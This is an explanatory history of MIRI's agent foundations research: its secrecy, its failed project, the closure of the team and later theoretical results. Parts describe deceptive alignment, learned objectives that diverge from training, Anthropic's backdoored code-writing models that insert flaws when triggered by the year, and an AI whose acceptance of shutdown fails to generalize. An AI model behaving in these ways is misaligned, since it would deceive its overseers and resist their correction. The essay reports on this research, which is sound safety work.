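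Other people pointed out how nondisclosure could affect those outside MIRI. TurnTrout, a student planning a dissertation on agents with limited aims, expected to be frustrated if it duplicated insights MIRI already had. Donald Hobson raised the case of people who might join MIRI in five years and were preparing by reading its work. Hobson suggested posting rough notes once the researchers were confident that a topic was safe, since dedicated readers wouldn't need a polished paper.

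The policy did not suit all of MIRI's engineers either. Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer who joined in 2018, wrote after about 16 months that he had enjoyed working there and had been given a lot of freedom. But he said some of what he wanted to do didn't seem to work in secret, because he needed much more outside feedback. His role in the secret projects was mostly peripheral, and he helped when one came close to something he knew about.

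Secrecy also made it harder for MIRI to report its progress. Scott Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI's published work would show in 2018. The published results fell short of his predictions in three of five categories, but more of the research had stayed private than he expected, so MIRI said the scores were not a good guide to its overall progress. It then stopped making such predictions because it couldn't tell what it would disclose.

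Garrabrant, Abram Demski, Evan Hubinger and Alex Appel continued to publish, as did the research associates Vanessa Kosoy and Stuart Armstrong. But MIRI said that its nondisclosure policy also covered most of its research outside the 2017 projects, and that the part it published was unrepresentative. Outsiders therefore can't assume that they have seen everything the theorists produced in these years, or that they know which attempts failed.

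### From excitement to "largely failed"

In 2018 Soares wrote that none of the people involved expected the research to "die soon", and that some hoped it would eventually open the way to all the basic problems of aligning an AI for limited tasks. He also said that useful connections kept appearing between parts of the work that had looked unrelated. His example was the solution to the successor problem that he said he had found in this period but never published. In its review of the year, MIRI called progress on the new directions "steady and significant", though much slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software.

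In November 2019 Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who also recruited for it, took public questions in *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He described his technical work as thinking about various kinds of math and "implementing things related to the math", and warned that he couldn't answer many questions about it.

A few weeks later, MIRI (2019) told donors that it had added eight research staff in two years and would soon have a research team of 20. It hoped to hire about ten more by the end of 2021. Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected but steady. He and his colleagues would stare for hours at something they couldn't do, realize they had been thinking about it wrongly, and come away feeling much clearer. They might discover that three seemingly unrelated problems all called for order theory, the mathematics of how things can be ranked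 or arranged in sequence. He was disappointed at how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion. He had expected more exciting results by then, but thought they would come "reasonably soon".

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. One reason was that it was moving too slowly. They thought the field had only until powerful AI arrived, so a project that slow was not worth continuing even if it might eventually have succeeded.

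During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers moved to rural areas, where they lived and worked together. They reported faster feedback and more experiments aimed at the questions their plans depended on. MIRI said the biggest change of plan that resulted was its decision to move away from the 2017 work. Some staff left, some took up other experiments, and some tried to rescue the old projects. Many of them, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory.

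These reports help test how MIRI measured progress. Its researchers judged their work mainly by whether it made them less confused. In 2019 Soares felt less confused every week, but a year later he had given up on the main project. The gains may have been real but too slow, as he partly believed, or the researchers may have been clearing up confusions that had little to do with whether the approach would work. Either way, Soares had used his sense of growing clarity to predict whether exciting results were near, and it was a poor guide. The program's theorists had relied on much the same sense when they argued that reviewers undervalued their papers, although they had also published mathematics that others could examine.

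### Learning from a failure nobody can inspect

Soares named three possible causes but did not know which was responsible. He and his colleagues might have carried out the project badly, the domain might be inherently difficult, or the theory behind the project might be flawed.

The lesson depends on why the research failed. If the team carried out a sound idea badly, better managers or engineers might succeed with it, and the failure is only weak evidence about the limits of talented people. If the domain is inherently difficult, the failure supports the more pessimistic readings of MIRI's record. If the theory was flawed, the failure counts against this particular replacement for gradient descent but not against other designs.

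With the code and notes, outsiders could start to separate these possibilities. Prototypes that worked on small problems until the software became unmanageable would suggest bad execution. If they failed on the simplest cases for reasons the theory couldn't explain, the theory would more likely be at fault. Soares had all of this material and still couldn't decide, so publishing it might not have settled the question, but it would have let people who didn't share his assumptions examine it.

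Secrecy may have contributed to the failure, though Soares did not list it as a cause. In 2016 an outside reviewer had found gaps in one of MIRI's proofs that Soares had not expected anyone to find. Outsiders had no such chance to find a mistake in the new theory in 2018, when correcting it would have saved the most work. But the researchers may be right that they would have had fewer ideas if they had worked in public. The project had no open version for comparison, so the data Clark hoped for don't show whether secrecy sped up or slowed the research.

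Outsiders can be fairly sure that the project failed by its leaders' standards. An organization that depends on donations has little reason to invent a failure, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter because its plans were unsettled. Its optimistic reports deserve more caution, since those from 2018 and 2019 came with appeals for recruits or money.

The failure is a poor test of what theorists can do alone, whatever caused it. The projects depended on engineers and working software, and MIRI chose many of the staff more for programming ability than for taste in foundational questions. The theorists had become one part of a larger and more practical organization, so these years don't count in full toward the decade of pure theory that some people attribute to MIRI. The failure is some evidence against the idea that the theorists only needed to start building things, but it is weak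 evidence because the software tested MIRI's own constructions and not the AI systems that other developers were training.

MIRI does not appear to have released the technical work since. One argument for the policy was that the institute could decide later what to share and with whom. In late 2025, during a discussion of MIRI's fundraising appeal, a potential donor asked for basic facts about projects too dangerous to describe in detail: roughly what kind of work they were, how many hours they had taken, whether they were still going, and whether they had affected anything.

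Duncan Sabien, the MIRI employee who praised the agent foundations team in the same discussion, replied that the institute published no full list of its outputs because it wanted donors who would pay for unusual experiments without a justification for each one, not because of secrecy. Sabien described "the research push of 2020/2021" as an ambitious project with many people and a speculative idea, and called it absolutely the right bet despite its lack of results. The dates don't quite match those of the undisclosed research, so Sabien may have meant a later effort or the last stage of the projects begun in 2017.

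A project can fail and still have been worth trying, but judging that requires knowing how likely it was to succeed beforehand. Sabien thought MIRI's staff were good at estimating such chances, but gave no figures for this project. Anyone who now wants to replace gradient descent with something more transparent has to start without knowing which approaches MIRI tried or where they failed.

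## Why did MIRI's leaders lose hope and close the team?

After giving up on their main undisclosed project in 2020, Soares and Yudkowsky looked for another technical plan they could believe in and did not find one. In the following years, they explained their pessimism by saying both that the problems are too hard and that the work is too slow for the time left.

Alignment work is too slow if it would not finish before someone builds a dangerously powerful AI. For example, if alignment would take 30 years at the current rate of progress and that AI is 10 years away, the researchers will fail, but they would succeed if governments could delay the AI by 25 years. The problems are too hard if the people now working on them would never solve them, however much time they had. Only the claim that the problems are too hard concerns the limits of talented theorists.

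### The statements of 2021 and 2022

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions from mostly anonymous guests in an online chat, and MIRI published the transcript that November. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out "through hard work alone". When a guest asked whether the main difficulty was technical or social, he said it was technical, but his explanation depended on a deadline. He expected that after one group built a dangerous AI, another would follow within three months to two years. The first group would have to align a system powerful enough to stop the others, and he thought this was too hard to do in two years.

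Yudkowsky also argued that if alignment research continued at its current pace for N years, it would be nowhere near ready for the AI that existed by then. Another guest objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that he valued decades of small steps as much as the guest did, but suspected the guest of expecting more time and an easier problem. His argument in 2021 therefore relied on his beliefs that the problem was very hard and that very little time remained.

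He called alignment research "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". He said Paul Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but that something might go right if the field had ten more people like Christiano. He credited people at MIRI with some useful notions "here and there", such as Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, agents that choose at random among the better actions instead of always taking the best one. He didn't mention logical induction, which Soares had valued highly in 2018, but this was an offhand list in a chat, so the omission proves little.

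On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fools' joke, but he was serious about the pessimism. A reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarizes his argument that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a workable strategy or is on track to find one. By its account, he still thought people should do whatever most improves the odds of survival, however small. The reply objects that the slogan is demotivating.

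That June Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He thought the situation was deadly because they had no such textbook and would have to succeed on the first attempt that mattered. Other sciences have had generations to try and discard theories. On this account, alignment is hard mainly because researchers can't learn from failure, rather than because it is too deep for human minds.

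Soares went further in 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem*, where he called it "flatly false" that he was pessimistic because alignment was extraordinarily difficult on a technical level. He compared the technical difficulty to that of mastering any other scientific field, perhaps somewhat harder than physics in some respects and easier in others. He was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on the hard parts, and he expected most people to see the need only when it was too late.

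Soares illustrated one hard part of alignment with an imaginary company that trains an AI in many video games and teaches it to let certain characters remove it from play. The AI behaves well, so the company thinks alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes much more capable in situations far from its training. Its skills still work there, because accurate reasoning is useful everywhere, but its willingness to be shut down does not carry over. Soares thought humanity could solve problems this hard if it tried.

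### The turn to policy

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained the change of strategy in January 2024. MIRI had lost hope "in anyone finding technical solutions in time", and had gained some hope of persuading governments to halt AI development. Some of the staff had not expected OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to be so impressive, or members of the public to take the danger so seriously. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week.

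This was a reversal for Yudkowsky, who in the 2021 chat had doubted that public fear would cause a delay of more than a few months or years, and had asked what the delay would be for. In 2024 MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. So MIRI closed the team partly because policy work had begun to look like a better use of its effort. That makes the closure weaker evidence against the research than it would be if MIRI had acted only because the research had reached a dead end.

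A poll of most MIRI researchers in the fall of 2023 shows why the time limit mattered so much. Their median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), as defined by the forecasting site Metaculus, was 9 years. Most expected it in under ten years, but one answer of 52 raised the mean to 14.6.

By then, almost nine years had passed since MIRI released its agenda, and its researchers had largely solved one of the six problems. Someone who accepted the median expected to have about nine more years. At the same rate, MIRI would solve one more problem in that time and leave four open. This calculation is crude because the problems differ in size and a single idea might solve several. But it gives a sufficient reason to stop, even for someone who thinks the same people would solve all the problems in 50 years. The researcher who answered 52 had a much better reason to continue.

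Yudkowsky also made the stronger claim. In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Wei Dai quoted a tweet in which Yudkowsky said he no longer believed that this civilization would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thought it would need more intelligent people first. One of his reasons was that academic institutions can't tell real alignment work from bogus work. That reason concerns how society judges research as well as how well individuals think, so even this statement isn't about the theorists' ability alone.

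A MIRI employee in the same discussion quoted Soares's "flatly false" remark to show that he and Yudkowsky differed, and added that some colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares. Yet both men held that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of ability. Soares's two positions are compatible if he thought that unenhanced people could eventually solve the problem but that relying on them was too dangerous. Still, he is one of the two leaders most often cited for the view that alignment is beyond present-day humans, and he has rejected a version of it.

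### The parting in 2024

Soares and Yudkowsky set up the agent foundations team and were its sponsors within MIRI. When they lost hope in it, MIRI considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group that would raise its own restricted funds under MIRI's legal umbrella, as the research group AI Impacts did. MIRI eventually chose to separate from the team completely, while praising its "stellar work".

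MIRI wrote that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It had begun scaling back its own research in late 2020. Lack of money doesn't explain the decision to close the team. At the end of 2024 MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserve, after spending about $5.6 million that year.

One reader of the June announcement asked why MIRI, if it wanted to pause AI development, wouldn't keep sponsoring people whose slow research could use the extra time. Even if smarter humans were to finish the job, the reader argued, they would benefit from inheriting as much earlier work as possible. A MIRI employee answered that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and was open to projects that would pay off only after a pause, but its leaders lacked enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations. The employee still thought the world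 was better off with the team than without it.

This exchange suggests that lack of time was not the only reason. If it had been, campaigning for more time should have made the team look more valuable. The leaders must also have doubted that this line of research would be a good use of a pause, or thought it wasn't worth their attention while they campaigned for one. They have not publicly explained how much each reason mattered.

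### Dissent inside and outside

In a footnote to the January 2024 update, a colleague named Lisa disagreed with the new priorities. She was probably Lisa Thiergart, whom Bourgon thanked for comments. She supported a short-term push for regulation but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. She wanted more staff doing experiments, and technical work on questions such as how regulators should measure safety. She thought the theorists' experience could help there too, by supplying frameworks for the standards. She was defending research at MIRI, but not the original hope that a theory of agents would lead to aligned AI.

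Abram Demski, one of the departing theorists, kept that hope. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he wrote in August 2024 that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that the process leading to that decision had taken much of his research time that year. Several people, including some at MIRI, had advised him to continue roughly the same work, and he planned to keep studying when one intelligent system can trust another. He also believed, "contrary to some views at MIRI", that secrecy had slowed the research considerably by removing feedback. If he was right, the leaders had themselves slowed the research whose pace they were judging.

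Demski had an obvious interest in believing that his work was worth funding, and the leaders had an interest in defending their new strategy. The advice Demski received from inside MIRI is harder to dismiss. Duncan Sabien's praise for the team in 2025 also shows that some staff didn't see the closure as a judgment of the theorists' achievements.

Some outsiders who valued the research came to favor the separation. One had drafted an open letter against it, arguing that such a team should be ready in case AI systems became able to speed up its work. After talking to the researchers, this person decided that the team would be better off raising its own money and choosing its own problems than staying in an organization that had lost hope in it.

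### What MIRI has said since

Soares and Yudkowsky repeated their warning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), though it is more conditional than the title suggests. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that superhuman AI would be "a death sentence" if people built it soon, with anything like modern methods and the present understanding of AI. In May 2026 MIRI again predicted that building it "using present methods" would most likely lead to catastrophe. Neither statement implies that people can't find better methods.

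MIRI now campaigns mainly for more time. MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), describes work toward a global halt, including a sample treaty. It also quotes the AI company Anthropic, which supports having the option to pause so that alignment research can "keep up". In the autumn, Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed, on MIRI's behalf, a statement about the threat of extinction, and another post on the MIRI blog welcomed calls by AI executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown.

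The June newsletter also reports that an OpenAI model solved a well-known open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Results like this support the staff's short timelines but complicate the argument from speed, because AI that can do original mathematics might also help theorists prove things faster. MIRI's old objection still applies to part of the work. A deceptive assistant could do harm in the choice of theorem, because a computer can check a proof but can't check whether the theorem captures what people mean by a safe agent.

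### How much the leaders' pessimism proves

Outsiders have good reason to believe Soares and Yudkowsky's conclusion that their own project wasn't working. They knew about failed attempts that nobody outside MIRI could inspect. They had also wanted the research to succeed, and had recruited people and raised money based on those hopes. Their statements from 2020 and 2021 deserve the most trust, because they didn't yet have an alternative. By 2024 their case for a halt depended on the claim that research would not succeed in time, so they had much less to lose by repeating it.

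Their judgment of everyone else's prospects is less reliable. They believed that nearly all other alignment researchers were avoiding the central difficulties. If so, those researchers' failure is almost no evidence of how hard the difficulties are, and the only useful evidence comes from the few people who did face them. A commenter on the 2024 update put their number at perhaps 10 to 20, many with similar assumptions, and compared them to physicists before Einstein. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but would not give up their traditional notions of space and time, so the field seemed stuck until someone did. Logical induction also came suddenly after a long period without success, so it is risky to predict the next ten years from the average pace of the last ten.

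The leaders' earlier forecasts are another reason for caution. Soares was hopeful about the undisclosed research in 2018, two years before he gave up on its main project. Wei Dai recalled arguing in 2011 that MIRI was overconfident about solving alignment quickly, and thought it had probably become overconfident about how hard the problem was. Dai still put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about half.

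Yudkowsky's record of predicting AI progress is mixed. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* pointed out that he had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI, mocked neural networks and played down the importance of computing power. In the 2021 chat, he said that GPT-3 "doesn't scale" and expected AGI to look more like MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. The most capable systems since then have developed from language models like GPT-3. He was right, though, that AI would learn to predict how proteins fold, which some people had doubted. His mistakes about which kind of AI would arrive first count against treating his confidence as evidence in itself, though they don't refute his views on alignment.

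Other well-informed people have reached very different conclusions. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* lists estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity: about 30% from people working on alignment, 35% from the forecaster Eli Lifland and over 90% from Yudkowsky. An Anthropic researcher wrote in *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* that his views resembled Soares's, except that he saw too little evidence to predict confidently how hard the remaining problems would be. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the 2025 book's argument lacked empirical support. They published this on their own AI company's website, so they were not neutral either.

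The first commenter on the June 2024 announcement asked for a postmortem of the agent foundations research. MIRI does not appear to have published one, so outsiders don't know which results or failed attempts made its leaders lose hope.

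## What has the research produced since 2017?

MIRI's theorists kept publishing after logical induction, although the nondisclosure policy covered much of their work. Most of their public papers introduce new concepts, and few offer a solution to a problem from the 2014 agenda. Since the team left MIRI in 2024, its former members and several independent researchers have continued the work.

### Embedded agency

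*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what makes it hard to describe an agent that is part of its world. It compares Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is too small to hold a full model of her world, and because she is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, the world can alter her and she can alter herself. AIXI, the idealized agent based on Solomonoff's predictor, is a good theory of Alexei, but nobody has an equally good theory of Emmy.

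The survey regroups the 2014 agenda around four questions: how an agent makes decisions, how it models a world larger than itself, how it can trust a more intelligent successor, and how it keeps its own parts from working against it. The 2014 agenda had no separate topic for the last question. For example, an agent that wants to save the world might create a helper that only wants to make money, and the helper might then suggest profitable plans that destroy the world.

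The choice between $5 and $10 can trap an agent that uses a logical inductor, and it can also trap one that relies on proofs. The second agent looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the $5 if it proves that the $5 is better, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".

1. If there were a proof of P, the agent would find it and take the $5.
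2. P would then be true. The agent would get $5, and logicians count "if it takes the $10 it gets nothing" as true whenever the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. Arithmetic can prove all this, so it proves that a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves P.

An agent that searches for long enough finds this proof and takes the $5. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the reasoning contains no mistake. The agent lacks a sound way to work out what would happen if it took an action that it won't take.

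### Cartesian frames and finite factored sets

Garrabrant then developed two mathematical frameworks for describing agents. In *Embedded Agency*, the boundary between Emmy and her world is unclear. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, studied what happens when one draws that boundary in different places. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of acts, a set of states of the environment, and a rule that gives the outcome for each pair. For a driver choosing a road, it might look like this, with higher numbers for outcomes the driver prefers:

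| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the driver discovers a country road that is worth 6 in any weather, the frame gains a row. The theory defines exactly how the original frame fits inside the larger one. A driver with fewer options counts as a subagent of the driver with more, so the theory can also describe how a person after making a promise relates to the same person before it, or how a sales department relates to its company.

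Mathematicians already knew Cartesian frames as Chu spaces, so Garrabrant and his co-authors had many ready-made tools. But the theory assumes, without explaining how, that an agent can choose freely among its acts. The $5 and $10 example shows how hard such a choice is to explain for an agent that can reason about its own program.

The other framework concerns time. Judea Pearl's methods can often work out from statistics which of several variables came first, but someone has to supply the variables. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) tries to remove that requirement. It starts with only a set of possible outcomes and considers every way to break it into independent questions, called a factorization. Two coin tosses have four possible outcomes, and this set has four factorizations. Three come from asking any two of these questions: what the first coin shows,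 what the second coin shows, and whether they match. The fourth is the single question of which outcome occurred.

Suppose a machine copies a bit and makes a mistake 10% of the time, whatever the bit is. The original is a 1 in 90% of cases. An observer has many pairs of bits but doesn't know which is the original. Pearl's basic method, using only the two bits as variables, shows that they are correlated but not which came first. Garrabrant's method also uses whether the bits match. Matching is independent of the original, since errors are equally likely for a 0 and a 1, but it is not independent of the copy. From this difference, the observer can infer that the original came first.

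His main theorem states that two variables are unrelated in the structure of a factored set exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that the structure allows. The theorem also covers independence given a third variable. The paper leaves infinite sets to later work. Garrabrant found that a standard online encyclopedia of integer sequences did not include the number of factorizations of a set, and he added it in April 2021. The idea was apparently both simple and new, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of good conceptual work, but this does not show whether it helps anyone build a safe agent.

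### When no hypothesis fits the world

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and gains confidence in those that predict well. The usual guarantees assume that one hypothesis on the list is true. An agent inside the world can't rely on that assumption, because the world may contain other agents at least as complicated as itself.

Solomonoff's predictor can fail on a very easy pattern. If every second bit in an endless string copies the one before it, and no program could generate the other bits, the predictor may never become reliably confident about the copies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use an earlier theorem that shows this failure in their paper *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. A standard adjustment to the predictor fixes this case, but they doubt that it would also work for patterns that involve chance.

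Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate, and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem. It allows a hypothesis, such as "every second bit copies the one before", to describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges an action by the worst distribution in the set.

For example, a hypothesis might be that slot machine A pays between 40 and 60 cents a round on average and machine B pays 50. An adversary can set A's average anywhere in its range. The worst case is 40 cents for A and 50 for B, so an agent that knows the hypothesis plays B. An agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true has to learn to do almost as well. Its regret after T rounds is

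T × (the best guaranteed average under the true hypothesis) − (its expected total reward).

Kosoy set out this problem in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) covered richer problems, including some in which a hypothesis recommends one action in each situation and predicts nothing about the other actions. Neither paper showed that a computer could do the learning quickly. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gave a fast algorithm for a special case in which the rewards and constraints are linear.

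A simple version of their learner keeps a set of average outcomes it considers possible. If the set contains no outcome for some option, the learner tries that option. Otherwise it picks the option with the best worst case, plays it many times and averages the results. If the average falls outside the set, it enlarges the set. Because the set starts small, untested options can look better than they are, which makes the learner explore. In the refined version, regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

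Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several versions with slightly weaker simplifying assumptions are NP-hard, so they have no fast algorithm unless P equals NP. This is a warning sign for anyone who hopes for a compact theory of agency, but it comes from one family of problems, and the slower guarantees still hold for a much larger class.

### Optimizers that arise in training

The best-known public contribution of these years is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a machine learning paper with hardly any mathematics. In it, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked what happens if training produces a system with its own goal. MIRI supported the research, and Garrabrant was one of the five authors.

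Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap holds water in because its designers searched for a good shape, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Most neural networks that classify images probably don't search either. But a network could learn to search if searching is a good way to score well in training. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training process that produced it the base optimizer.

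A trained agent's objective can differ from the one used to train it. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door in a series of mazes, and every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will score equally well. If the developers then use a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent that seeks red things will skilfully navigate to a red object instead of the door. The inner alignment problem is getting the learned objective to match the training objective, and the outer alignment problem is getting the training objective to match what the developers want.

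In the most worrying case, which the paper calls deceptive alignment, the system understands the training objective and scores well on it only as a means to some other goal. More training on the same objective might then make no difference, because the system's behavior already looks right.

Hubinger and colleagues admitted that they understood very little about when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, but their distinctions gave experimenters something to test. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. In 2024 Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, led a team that trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training. Neither experiment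 shows that a network carries out an internal search, so the idea of a mesa-optimizer remains less well tested than the failures it was meant to explain.

This is good evidence for deconfusion as MIRI described it. The paper gave people clearer questions, though it proved no theorem that a reviewer could grade for difficulty. Unlike most of the program's earlier work, it also concerned the neural networks that developers were already building.

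### After the team left MIRI

The theorists who left in 2024 did not form a new institute. Supporters set up a network called AFFINE, which applied on behalf of several of the theorists to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on existential risk. AFFINE received only fairly small amounts, and researchers still mostly applied for money individually. Abram Demski raised some of his through Manifund, a website where donors fund particular projects. In spring 2025 he supervised four people through AI Safety Camp, a program for newcomers. One of the four was Norman Hsia, who co-wrote *Understanding Trust*.

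Kosoy took a more academic route. According to a profile page, Kosoy leads research at CORAL, directs AI research at ALTER, and is a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel. Kosoy's alignment research is also the doctoral research, so it now has the supervision that the 2016 reviewers thought MIRI's researchers lacked.

The field is still small. Iliad announced the third in a series of conferences on agent foundations, planned for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University on 2–6 March 2026. The topics included decision theory, learning theory, causality and logical induction.

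### Concepts that two minds would share

The diamond-making AI of the 2014 agenda has to identify the concept of a diamond in whatever model of the world it learns. If its concepts could be completely unlike human ones, nobody could be sure what it was aiming at. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work outside MIRI, looked for concepts that any good model would have to contain.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

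- **Mediation:** Once Alice knows the variable, X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** Alice could work out the variable from X₁ alone, or from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas is an example. Two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so one can measure it in either. Given the temperature, how individual molecules move in one part reveals nothing about the other.

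If Alice's variable meets both conditions, it must be a function of any variable Bob uses that also meets the mediation condition. Everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variable, and that includes Alice's variable. The converse holds because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable. For Alice's concept to be translatable whatever he chooses, she must be able to recover it from either one, which is the redundancy condition.

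The theorems still hold approximately when their conditions hold approximately, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. But many sets of observations have no interesting natural latent at all. Alice and Bob must also agree in advance on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂. Nothing guarantees that human values correspond to a natural latent.

Sam Eisenstat, a former MIRI researcher, developed a similar theory called condensation. Demski's review, *Condensation*, explains it using the example of an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions by fetching every notebook labeled with any of those questions, and the manager wants them to carry as few pages as possible. Suppose that fluid mechanics and population dynamics each need 100 pages of their own, plus the same 50 pages on differential equations. If the shared material has its own notebook, clerks carry 150 pages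 for a visitor who asks about one subject and 250 for a visitor who asks about both. If each subject's notebook included a copy of the shared material, they would carry 300 pages for the second visitor. If everything were in one notebook, they would carry 250 pages even for the first.

Condensation rewards an arrangement in which each idea has its own place, whereas ordinary compression minimizes total length, often by producing an unreadable jumble. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly optimal arrangements contain nearly equivalent concepts, so people who organize the same information well can translate between their schemes. But a perfect arrangement is possible only under strict conditions, such as that a single example must be enough to identify every general concept behind it.

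The theories fit together, since one can turn any natural latent into a condensation with a single shared concept. Two researchers started from different questions and reached compatible answers, which is some evidence that there is a theory to find. The evidence would be stronger if they had not belonged to the same small community.

### Predicting strings

Kosoy's other 2026 project concerns the gap between ideal reasoners and real ones. In *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026), Kosoy wanted a fast method for predicting the next symbol in a string that has a proven limit on its mistakes and almost never errs on a rich class of patterns. Solomonoff's predictor can't run on any computer, and deep learning works very well in practice but has few strong guarantees.

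A good test is the Thue–Morse sequence. It begins with 0, and each step appends a copy of everything so far with the 0s and 1s swapped, giving 01, then 0110, then 01101001, and so on. The sequence never settles into a repeating cycle, but a very short set of instructions produces it by defining short blocks and then joining earlier blocks into longer ones.

The number of mistakes Kosoy's algorithm makes is at most proportional to m log n, where n is the length of the string and m is the size of the smallest set of such instructions. For sequences like Thue–Morse, m grows like log n, so this bound grows like (log n)². With logarithms to base 2, (log n)² is about 400 for a million symbols and 900 for a billion. The algorithm relies on LZ77, a compression method from the 1970s that zip files still use. Kosoy knew of nobody who had used it for prediction before.

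The sequel, *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026), deals with patterns formed by interleaving strings like the teeth of a zip. Its predictor covers more patterns but has no useful limit on memory use. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) restricts the patterns again and gets a predictor that needs little time and memory, at least on highly structured strings. It is an open problem whether a predictor must always cover fewer patterns to run faster.

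The algorithms in these three papers on strings are among the few results in the tradition that someone could run on a computer today. But they cover only strings that involve no chance. Kosoy calls this setting a toy model and had not tried the first algorithm on real text. Kosoy hopes to extend the method to random processes and then to agents that act. That goal is still far off, though the work progressed quickly within a single year.

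### Who uses the results

*Risks from Learned Optimization* has had the most influence on people who build and test AI systems. Reflective oracles have been well received among theorists. Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI and works at Google DeepMind, and Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo call the version of AIXI built on them an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embedded agency. They also use the oracles to give Self-AIXI, a more recent design, what it needs to learn about its own behavior. Their main reservation is that the theory still assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves its implications for a self-improving system unclear.

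Specialists also disagree about how much the oracles achieved. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein presented their 2016 result as solving the problem of players whose beliefs include each other's real strategies. Kosoy and Pathak credit the oracles with progress but say that finding a general and natural class of strategies is still an open problem.

The other frameworks have found few users outside the field, though the newest work has had little time to spread. Cartesian frames and finite factored sets offer tools for philosophy and statistics, and natural latents might help people interpret neural networks, but these uses are mostly hopes so far.

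### Where the problems of 2014 stand

Judged by the agenda's own standard, which asked for exact ideals and not for practical programs, the six problems stand as follows.

| Problem | Known in 2014 | Known in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeling a world that contains the agent | Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI, which stand outside the world | Reflective oracles describe ideal agents that model each other. Infra-Bayesian learners can use partial hypotheses. Natural latents and condensation show when concepts translate. | Partly solved |
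| Logical uncertainty | Methods whose probabilities become coherent in the limit but miss patterns along the way | Logical induction gives a good definition of the ideal, with no useful guarantee of speed. | Largely solved as an ideal |
| Decision theory | Updateless decision theory and programs that cooperate by proof | Functional decision theory is more precise, and some learners succeed in Newcomb's problem. Nobody has a general theory of logical counterfactuals. | Open |
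| Trusting a smarter successor | The Löbian obstacle and partial escapes from it | Logical inductors trust their own future beliefs. No accepted theory covers a successor's decisions. | Partly solved |
| Corrigibility | Utility indifference, which removes the motive to protect the shutdown button | Researchers know precisely why several proposals fail, but have no accepted design that meets all the 2015 requirements. | Open |
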